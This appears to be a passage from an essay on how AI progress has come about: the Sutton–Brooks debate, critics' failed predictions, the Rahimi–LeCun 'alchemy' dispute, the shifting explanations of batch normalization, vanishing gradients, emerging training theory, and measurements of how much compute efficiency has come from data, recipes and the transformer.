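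Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning had moved human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it. People designed the networks that label pictures to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the frame, because making a network learn this would take far more computing. People also design the training procedure and add human knowledge by labeling the pictures. Brooks mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person would have known that stop signs are red, but the network had no reliable way to work out an object's true color from the color in the image. He added that the chips in a self-driving car used 2,500 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

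Evidence on Brooks's main example came the following year, when researchers at Google applied a transformer to pictures, giving it little built-in information about how images work. It did worse than the specialized networks when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, and better when trained on 300 million. Sutton could say that the built-in knowledge had become unnecessary, and Brooks could say that replacing it took hundreds of millions of pictures.

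Deep Blue supports both of them in a similar way. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is enough to look less than seven half-moves ahead without pruning and about 13 with perfect pruning. But grandmasters had helped tune how it judged positions, so it contained plenty of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest conventional program.

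Much of the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks is about which human contributions to count. Sutton was concerned with knowledge of a particular subject, which researchers have to supply again for each new problem, while Brooks counted all the thought that goes into a system. Designing a network that can handle text, pictures and proteins takes ingenuity, but researchers have to do most of that work only once. Sutton's advice is therefore the better guide to where to put effort, though Brooks is right that somebody still has to have the ideas. Sutton has come to doubt that today's language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written.

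### How the predictions turned out

Researchers who thought something was missing made claims about four tasks that computers have since mastered, including chess and translation, discussed above. Another was Go, where a player has so many possible moves that the pruning used for chess is not enough. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous". He thought people divide the board into areas, analyze each one and then consider how they interact, and that programs lacked this ability.

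He also wrote that common sense was the area in which AI was farthest from human level, and that more new ideas were needed. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to test it with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so the answer can't be found from grammar alone. Levesque named these sentences Winograd schemas after the author of the blocks program, and they closely resemble Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a pretrained language model had reached about 90 percent after extra training on some 40,000 similar sentences.

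| Task | Who thought something was missing | What solved it | Was that a new idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Dreyfus: awareness of the whole board. McCarthy: recognizing patterns and dividing up the position | Deep Blue (1997): pruned search on special chips, with scoring tuned by experts | Mostly no. Pruned search was about forty years old |
| Go | McCarthy: dividing the board into areas | AlphaGo (2016): neural networks trained on human games and self-play, guiding a search that samples possible continuations | Partly. The sampling search dated from 2006, and DeepMind combined it with known kinds of network |
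| Translation | Bar-Hillel: knowledge of the world. Dreyfus: tolerance of ambiguity | Neural networks with attention, trained on very large amounts of text | Yes, compared with anything available in the 1960s |
| Common-sense language tests | McCarthy: new ideas for representing everyday facts and reasoning with them | Pretrained transformers (2019) | Yes, compared with 2007. No, compared with 2018 |

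The last row shows how much the answer depends on the date. McCarthy could fairly say in 2007 that the field lacked an idea, since the transformer was ten years away. The same claim would have been wrong in 2018, because more training of an existing kind of model was enough.

None of the four solutions contains the idea its critic had asked for, at least not because a programmer put it there. Deep Blue had no fringe consciousness, and nobody taught AlphaGo to divide the board into areas. The critics were much better at seeing that existing programs would fail than at identifying what those programs lacked.

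The table is also strongly biased because it lists only tasks that somebody has solved, so it can't include one that still needs a breakthrough. It leaves out Cyc, the most expensive attempt to reach general intelligence with techniques already available, and the many smaller programs that people abandoned without writing up what went wrong. Historians also prefer memorable forecasts. *AI prediction case study 2*, which discusses Dreyfus, comes from a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on "famous AI predictions", and a forecast as wide as five to 500 years for human-level AI is unlikely to become famous.

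People also misremember forecasts they have recorded. In 1988 Brooks mocked a Stanford professor who supposedly predicted in 1962 that people would be talking to neural networks in English within a year, making programming obsolete. When Brooks went back to the paper in 2025, he found that the professor, Bernard Widrow, had described a machine that people would teach in "the language of men" instead of programming it. Widrow planned to enlarge his network to 1,500 adjustable numbers in the following year, but he had not promised conversation by then. Brooks admitted overstating Widrow's claim, although he still thought it was wildly premature.

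Finally, people can change what they mean by intelligence after a machine succeeds, as the engineer did when Brooks showed him how an AI method worked. McCarthy made a more principled version of this move. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* he wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, this shows that its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He compared computer-chess tournaments to geneticists holding fruit fly races. His complaint is fair if the aim is to understand how people think, but by that standard no brute-force victory could show that known methods were enough.

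Researchers can also make the goal easier. McCarthy complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that many people had redefined AI so that humans did part of the work that a human-level program should do by itself.

In the early 1960s, Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND, suggested that critics name a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time and that a machine might one day accomplish. Dreyfus accepted the challenge with a list that included guessing riddles, translating natural languages and recognizing distorted patterns. He maintained that a machine able to do such things could not be a digital computer, but digital computers now do all three.

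## Can an AI method work well before anyone knows why?

Engineers relied largely on trial and error to develop the neural networks that mastered Dreyfus's tasks, and they often couldn't say why one design beat another. In December 2017 several well-known researchers argued in public about how much that matters.

### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

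Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, objected within days to Ali Rahimi's description of machine learning as "alchemy". In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He attributed this to theorists preferring simple phenomena and taking up complex ones only when they have practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, when nobody could prove that training would settle on an answer. He compared those researchers to people who look for their lost car keys under a street light because that's where they can see.

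The history of steam power supports LeCun, since engineers made their engines about fifteen times more efficient before anyone had a theory of them. But Rahimi wasn't asking engineers to wait for a theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical approaches were important and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small parts of a system, because researchers described only whole models and so their work "looks like magic" to a newcomer. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, called "because it worked" a justification of last resort and added that by rigor he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, of the kind physicists run to isolate one cause at a time.

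The two sides wanted evidence for different claims. LeCun was defending the use of a method, and a better result on a real task is enough to justify that. Rahimi and Recht accepted such results but were asking about the explanation that comes with a method. A good result supports that explanation only if the explanation predicted it and a rival explanation would have predicted something else.

One of the talk's examples shows why the explanation can matter. A colleague's network had stopped training properly after someone changed how the software rounded numbers, and Rahimi presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. Another colleague then found the cause. Adam, a popular training method, has a setting that is normally 0.999. The new rounding had turned it into 1, which made Adam divide by zero. Recht conceded that this was a software bug rather than a mystery of deep learning.

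Others were harsher than Rahimi. In a news report that Bownds (2018) excerpted on his blog, François Chollet, then at Google, complained that researchers rely on "folklore and magic spells". For example, they have favorite ways of choosing the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to a network's parameters, without knowing why one is better than another. LeCun didn't change his mind, and VentureBeat later reported his joke about people who think that theory "has some magical properties" and dismiss engineering as alchemy.

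Windows on Theory, a blog by theoretical computer scientists, also compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work on secrecy to alchemy. LeCun's argument is weaker for cryptography than for image classification. An engineer can measure an image classifier's accuracy by testing it on new pictures, but using a cipher doesn't show how secure it is, because a weak cipher works perfectly until someone breaks it. Unexplained methods are therefore safer to rely on when their failures are easy to see.

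### Batch normalization

Nearly everyone who trained image networks adopted batch normalization within a few years, and Rahimi used it as an example of something the field didn't understand. Rahimi had meant to add that "it works amazingly well in practice", but Recht says stage fright made him leave the sentence out.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, described it. A training program feeds a network examples in small batches. For each number that a layer computes, the program takes the $m$ values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that the number has across the batch and calculates their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It then computes

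$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

and passes $y_i$ on in place of $x_i$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the four values in a batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other parameters. It could learn to undo the normalization completely, so the method doesn't restrict what the network can represent. Once training is over, the program uses fixed averages, so that the answer for one picture doesn't depend on which other pictures are in the batch.

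Google researchers Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy added batch normalization to one of the best image classifiers of the time, and it reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed the speedup to reducing internal covariate shift, their term for how each layer's inputs keep changing as training changes the layers below it. They argued that a layer learns faster when its inputs keep the same mean and variance.

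The idea that batch normalization works by keeping the inputs steady was a much better explanation than "complexity" or "emergence", because it predicts that making the inputs unsteady again will remove the benefit.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, ran that experiment at MIT. They trained three versions of an image network: a standard one, one with batch normalization, and one with random noise added straight after each normalization. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, so each layer's inputs shifted even more than in the standard network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with batch normalization alone, and both did much better than the standard network. The standard network didn't train at all when the same noise was added to it.

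They also tried a definition of the shift that is closer to what training does. For each layer, they calculated how training would adjust its parameters, then updated all the layers below and calculated the adjustment again. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two adjustments should have been more similar with it than without it, but they were about as similar or less so. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the two adjustments were almost unrelated with batch normalization and nearly identical without it, yet the network with batch normalization learned far better.

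This is strong evidence against the 2015 explanation, although Santurkar and colleagues tested only a couple of kinds of network. They proposed a different explanation. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the parameters. Training measures the slope at the current position and takes a step downhill. In rough terrain the slope may be quite different at the end of the step, so only small steps are safe. Santurkar and colleagues found that batch normalization makes the landscape smoother, so the measured slope remains a good guide over a longer distance and training can take larger steps. They proved versions of this for a single layer. They also found that other ways of normalizing worked about as well, even though these let the inputs shift even more.

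### What happened to the replacement

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) then raised a problem for the smoothness explanation. It studied how sharply the landscape curves at the points training visits. Suppose training descends into a simple valley with curvature $a$, taking steps of size $\eta$. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$. With a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so training jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom each time. With a step size of 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and each jump lands further away. Training becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

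Standard analyses in optimization theory assume that the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature, stays below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness instead rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there while the loss continued to fall unevenly. This happened in many kinds of network, with and without batch normalization. So when each step uses the whole training set, networks trained at the same learning rate reach about the same sharpness with or without batch normalization, which means it doesn't make the loss surface smoother along the training path.

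Cohen and colleagues then re-examined the 2018 evidence. One of Santurkar and colleagues' graphs, for a step size of 0.1, shows a curvature of about 20 for both networks, which is $2/0.1$. Another shows a large advantage for batch normalization, but it measures smoothness over a distance 30 times longer than the training steps. When Cohen and colleagues measured smoothness over the actual step length, the advantage disappeared. Smoothness over the longer distance may still explain why batch normalization allows larger steps. But in their tests, the network with batch normalization also learned faster when both networks used the same step size, and smoothness along the path can't account for that.

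*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on how batch normalization speeds up training, although explanations based on optimization dominate. One rival finding is that, without the method, a few values deep in the network grow uncontrollably large. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes another result that Santurkar and colleagues proved, that batch normalization gives training a better starting point.

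The original explanation is still taught. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalization as a fix for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the shift and smoothness explanations complementary and considers the smoothness one more testable. That is generous to the older explanation, which failed a direct test in the noise experiment.

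The confusion did users little harm. They adopted batch normalization because it worked, and it kept working after its explanation failed, as LeCun would have expected. The confusion matters more to people who want to change the method, because they don't know which parts they can leave out. Many newer networks use a step that takes less computation and rescales the values without subtracting the mean. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) argues that subtracting the mean also kept a network's weights from drifting steadily negative, an unintended benefit, and that the drift is likely to return in these networks.

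### Layer-by-layer pretraining

In the early 2000s, neural networks with many layers usually performed worse than networks with one or two. The main exceptions were specialized image networks such as LeCun's. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a procedure that seemed to solve the problem.

They trained the network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the training pictures without labels, roughly by learning to reconstruct them. The program then froze that layer and trained the second to model the first layer's outputs in the same way, and so on up the network. It used labeled examples only at the end, to adjust all the layers together. (Language model pretraining, by contrast, trains all the layers at once.) On a standard set of handwritten digits, the 2006 network misclassified 1.25 percent of the test images, slightly better than the best general-purpose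 methods of the time.

Hinton and his colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, each added layer raises the guaranteed minimum for how well the network models its data. But practical networks didn't meet those conditions, and the theorem was about modeling pictures, not labeling them correctly.

Researchers offered two main explanations for the better labeling. Pretraining might give the network a starting point from which training could reach a low loss, or it might steer the network toward solutions that worked on new examples. In 2010 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues tested both explanations and found more support for the second. For example, pretraining hurt networks with small layers, as one would expect if it restricts what a network can learn.

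By then the method was already falling out of use. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that much of the difficulty of training deep networks came from how people chose the random starting weights, and they published a better rule. A year later, with Antoine Bordes, they showed that networks using a simpler nonlinear function could do as well without pretraining when they had enough labeled examples. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, had eight layers and learned from random starting weights on about 1.2 million labeled pictures.

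Judging by results in 2007, it was reasonable to conclude that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining. In fact they needed better initial weights, a better-behaved activation function and more data. Pretraining was still useful, because its success persuaded researchers to work on deep networks again, and some of them then found out what had been wrong. LeCun could fairly claim this as a case in which an unexplained method led to understanding, though it also shows that a method can succeed without being necessary.

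### Vanishing gradients

In his 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, worked out what had been wrong. His explanation is one of the better ones in deep learning, and following it takes only multiplication.

To adjust the first layer of a network, the training program has to know how a small change there would affect the loss. The change passes through every later layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. In a simple chain with one neuron per layer, the factor is the neuron's weight times the slope of its nonlinear function, so the effect of the first layer on the loss is

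$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n} \times f_2 \times f_3 \times \cdots \times f_n$$

where $h_1$ and $h_n$ are the outputs of the first and last layers and each $f$ is one layer's factor. If every factor is 0.9, then 100 of them multiply to about 0.00003. The first layer gets almost no information about how to improve, so it hardly learns. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and a tiny adjustment can wreck the network. Depth is only safe when the factors are close to 1.

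Many early networks used the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, ten such layers leave at most about a millionth of the signal. The function is nearly flat for large positive or negative inputs, which weakens the signal further.

An engineer who knows this can predict the failure before building the network and look for ways to bring the factors closer to 1.

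| Remedy | Effect on each layer's factor |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise | The slope is exactly 1 wherever the neuron is active |
| Scaled random starting weights | The typical factor is close to 1 when training begins |
| Batch normalization | Inputs stay away from the flat parts of the function |
| Residual connection | The factor has 1 added to it |

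A residual connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so the layer computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. During backpropagation, each layer then multiplies the gradient by $1 + F'(x)$ instead of $F'(x)$. If $F'$ is 0.01 in every layer, the product over 100 layers is $10^{-200}$ without residual connections and about 2.7 with them.

Hochreiter and his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same reasoning in 1997 to design the long short-term memory, a network for sequences whose memory cell multiplies its contents by 1 at each step. In 2015 Schmidhuber's group adapted the idea to networks with many layers. Later that year Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft won the main image-labeling contest with a 152-layer network that used plain residual connections. Nearly every large network since then, including the transformer, has used them.

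He and his colleagues gave a different reason for the design, though. They had found that an ordinary 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on its training pictures. They doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their networks already used batch normalization and the signals reaching the early layers looked healthy. They thought it was easier for a layer to learn a small change to its input than to learn to copy it. So the arithmetic explains why residual connections keep a very deep network trainable, but it isn't the whole reason they help.

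The same arithmetic has helped explain batch normalization. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes research by Soham De and Samuel Smith showing that, in networks with residual connections, batch normalization makes the signal mostly bypass the layers early in training, so a deep network starts out behaving like a shallow one. De and Smith then multiplied each layer's contribution by a learned number that starts at zero, and very deep networks trained without any normalization. Researchers who can replace a part with something simpler have good reason to think they understand what it did.

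### What weak understanding costs

The experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted are worth the effort, because without them researchers can't tell whether their field is improving. Pruning is the best-documented case of this problem. To prune a network, an engineer removes the parameters that seem to matter least, often the smallest ones, and trains the rest a little more to recover the lost accuracy. The smaller network needs less memory and can run on a phone.

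Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers, all but two published since 2010, and couldn't tell which pruning technique was best. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier one, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common pairing of the two appeared in only 22 papers. Where results overlapped, newer methods didn't consistently beat older ones. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented techniques from the 1980s.

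According to a news digest from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a side-by-side comparison of pruning methods gave no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Blalock and colleagues concluded only that nobody could determine how much progress the field had made. They found that pruning reliably shrinks networks with little loss of accuracy, but that switching to a better network design usually helped more.

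The digest lists similar audits:

- A 2019 analysis of search algorithms concluded that the best results dated from 2009.
- Another 2019 study reproduced seven neural networks for recommending things such as films. Six of them failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier, once someone had carefully tuned the simpler methods.
- Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared about a dozen versions of the loss used to train image-retrieval networks and found that accuracy had not improved since 2006, contrary to what their developers claimed.

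Tuning alone can produce an illusion of progress. Suppose an old method and a new one are equally good, and changing a method's settings moves its score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of half a point. A researcher tries 50 settings for the new method but leaves the old one's settings unchanged. The best of 50 random results is on average a little over two standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will appear better by about 1.1 points. If the next researcher does the same, published scores will keep rising even though the methods aren't improving.

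These audits covered narrow areas that somebody already had reason to doubt, so they don't show that AI as a whole had stalled, and it plainly hadn't. They do show that the trouble came more from careless comparison than from missing theory. Researchers can test whether a film recommender beats a ten-year-old one without knowing why it works. In the news report that Bownds excerpted, Rahimi made practical suggestions of this kind, such as ablation studies, in which researchers delete the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

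David Chapman, a former AI researcher, writes in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that a typical AI paper applies some kind of network to some kind of task and reports a percentage correct. He compares this to recording that today's squid is bigger than the last one, which is a fact but not a theory of squid. A higher percentage than last year's may be engineering progress, if people want that problem solved. Chapman argues that it isn't scientific progress unless someone knows where the improvement came from, and finding out usually takes many experiments on variants of the program and of the task.

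Chapman also gives engineers a reason to care why a method works. A company may find that its new system has raised the click rate on its advertisements by 0.73 percent, but if nobody knows why, the gain might reverse tomorrow. This doesn't fully answer LeCun, because AI has made a great deal of engineering progress without such explanations. But an unexplained improvement is hard to carry over to a new problem, since nobody knows which features of the old problem it depended on.

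Recht described a related difficulty. Practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual training method can handle it. A new method that lowers the loss faster may then do worse on new examples, because people chose everything else to suit the old one. This makes the old method hard to replace, even if it has no inherent advantage.

### What theory can now predict

By 2026 researchers could predict some aspects of training before running it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and argue that a "mechanics" of learning is forming, comparable to the branches of physics that deal with motion. They point out that researchers are unusually well placed to do this work because they wrote the rules of training and can measure every parameter at every step. Nothing about training is hidden, but its complexity makes it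 hard to understand.

The most useful prediction concerns the learning rate. Training wastes computing time if the rate is too small and fails if it is too large. The best value usually falls as networks get wider, meaning they have more neurons in each layer. A company can try dozens of learning rates on a small network, but not on one that takes months to train.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others worked out how to avoid the problem by studying networks of infinite width. They wrote the learning rate as

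$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and treated the size of the random starting weights similarly. They then asked which exponents would let an infinitely wide network keep learning useful features without its values blowing up. With the wrong exponents, the inner layers barely change however long training lasts. The right ones keep the best $\eta_0$ nearly the same at every width, as Simon and colleagues show with transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Engineers can therefore tune a small network and use the same setting on a large one, much as the Wrights tested model wings in their tunnel before building a glider. In 2022 Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost about 7 percent as much as one full training run.

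The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Researchers have some evidence that a few of the network's statistics settle quickly as it gets wider.

Theorists have also explained much of what Cohen and colleagues saw in 2021. When the curvature passes $2/\eta$, training starts to jump back and forth across the valley, farther each time. Because the loss isn't a perfect bowl, these jumps push training toward flatter ground. The curvature falls, the jumps die down, and the curvature begins to rise again. In 2025, Cohen and other colleagues used this explanation to approximate the jagged path of training with a smooth one that includes a penalty for curvature, and the smooth path closely matched the real one for realistic networks. The result holds for training that uses all the examples at every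 step. Extending it to the small batches used in practice is still an open problem. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in the first place.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge the larger gaps, writing that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". No theory can reliably calculate from the data and the network's design how quickly the loss will fall as developers add computing power, although the measured relationship is very regular. No one can explain why Adam and a newer method called Muon consistently beat plain gradient descent at training large language models.

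They accept LeCun's point about the steam engine. They think trial and error came first in AI, as it did with engines and airplanes, and that theory should now follow and replace some of the guesswork. They don't expect a theory of a whole language model soon, and in the meantime they offer small theories of particular parts. They also propose testing a theory of training by whether it can predict the exponents relating loss to model size, data and computing power before anyone measures them.

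## How much of AI's progress has come from new ideas?

Without a theory of training, nobody can calculate in advance how much a new idea will help. Researchers can still measure how much past ideas helped by adding them to a network or removing them and seeing what changes. These measurements are relevant to a late-2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether AI advances through a few large insights or many small ones.

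Yudkowsky described an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. He thought a few insights about intelligence might let a small team get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that innovations in most fields are numerous, modest and spread among many people, so no team should expect such a lead. He also thought that a mind depends more on how much it knows than on a clever design, and he admired Lenat's Cyc project for that reason. He later wrote that their main disagreement was over how large the undiscovered insights were.

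### Measuring what an idea is worth

A language model improves when its developers train it with more compute, give it better text to learn from, or improve the network's design and training procedure. Developers usually do all of this at once, so comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model doesn't show how much each change contributed. To measure that, researchers change one factor and hold the others fixed.

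They express the result as a compute efficiency gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old recipe needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. Gains multiply if the improvements don't interfere with each other, so a further gain of 2 would bring the total to 6.

The measurement depends on a regularity called a scaling law. When developers add compute and enlarge the model and its training data in step, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve:

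$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute and $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent $b$ of 0.093 for small transformers, and other groups have found values up to about 0.15. With $b = 0.1$, ten times the compute removes about 21 percent of the loss above $L_0$. Halving the loss above $L_0$ takes $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the compute.

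A company can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying for it. But a scaling law, like Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines, fits the data without explaining why the pattern holds. It doesn't explain why the exponent is near 0.1 or predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss.

People can also fit the curve wrongly. In 2020 a group at OpenAI including Jared Kaplan published scaling laws implying that developers should put most of their extra compute into bigger networks and little into more text. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that the number of parameters and the amount of data should grow at the same rate. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute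 and much less text. Researchers later traced the 2020 error to small test models and to details such as which parameters the group had counted. The episode resembles the Wrights' trouble with Smeaton's coefficient, because developers had designed large models using a badly measured number, which better measurement corrected.

### Data and model design since 2019

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) gathered a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's design, its starting weights, the training method and the learning-rate schedule. The first recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2 and the last was OLMo-2, an open model. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text collection, using various amounts of compute up to 10¹⁹ operations, to find out how much recent progress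 came from data.

They couldn't compare the models by loss, because each had learned from different text and would do best on text like its own. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Those scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the better data was worth a compute efficiency gain of 12.0, and the better recipes were worth 3.7. Together that makes about 44, or a little under 1.9 times a year for six years. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

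$$\frac{\log 12.0}{\log 12.0 + \log 3.7} = \frac{1.08}{1.08 + 0.57} \approx 0.65$$

So data accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The two kinds of improvement were also mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the data explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a new recipe rarely needed a particular text collection to be useful.

The improvements in data came from more text and better filtering. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole internet, and their builders train a program to predict which pages will improve a model. People had to think of these filters, so the 12.0 includes some progress that came from ideas. But each filter is a modest idea that someone can test by training a model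 on the filtered text, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As developers enlarge a network and spread its training over more chips, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow to finish. A new arrangement of normalization layers may save almost no compute on a small network but make it possible to train one a thousand times larger. Compute efficiency gains measured on small models don't include this benefit.

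The experiment was small. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 30,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough parameters to learn from mediocre text too, while small models need to use their few parameters well. Developers who filter too strictly also have to repeat text, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. The result is good evidence about small models but weak evidence about the largest ones. They also didn't test synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. If synthetic data doesn't help much, developers will eventually run out of good text to add.

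### The transformer's share

Patel and Han tested only transformer recipes because their study started in 2019. Project Hindsight similarly missed most undirected research because it started in 1945. A study that begins earlier gives much more credit to design.

The best-known estimate for a longer period comes from a group led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. In 2024, the group compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency every eight months. The amount of compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. On a log scale, better methods contributed 38 percent of the combined growth and compute contributed the rest. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high, because models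 that used better methods also tended to use more compute. That would lower the contribution of better methods to about a third.

Gundlach and colleagues, who work mostly at MIT, tried to identify the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older ones, one at a time. Changes to normalization and to the training method each gave less than a factor of 2, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave almost nothing. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer from the older long short-term memory (LSTM), predicts a total of 21.7, but the gains overlapped, and all the changes together gave only 7.9. Adding other people's estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network runs for each token) brought the total to about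 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the gap between the two kept widening. Matching an LSTM took a transformer 7.9 times less compute at a high loss and 29 times less at a lower one. This happens when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the old design has exponent $b$ and the new one a larger exponent $b'$, setting their losses equal shows that the compute efficiency gain grows as

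$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - b/b'}$$

where $C$ is the compute that the old design uses. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. With invented exponents of 0.075 and 0.1, it grows as $C^{0.25}$, so it becomes ten times larger whenever compute rises 10,000-fold. Most of the later changes to the transformer left its exponent almost unchanged, but the switch from LSTMs did not.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which by their trend was the size of a notable training run in 2023, and estimated the following gains since 2012.

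| Change | Compute efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

They conclude that progress has been lumpier than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. On this account, Yudkowsky did better than Hanson, because one change mattered more than all the others combined.

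I would put less weight on the exact figures, since they come from a very long extrapolation.

The largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The transformer and the corrected balance together still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the difference in exponents by 25 percent in either direction, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Their LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Similar uneven tuning misled people who compared pruning methods. A period with one big change also can't show how often such changes happen.

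The result also makes new ideas harder to judge. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from faster chips over ten years. A laboratory that tested the transformer only at that scale could have mistaken it for a minor improvement. Some designs may do worse than existing ones on small networks and better on large ones, and nobody will discover them without a large test.

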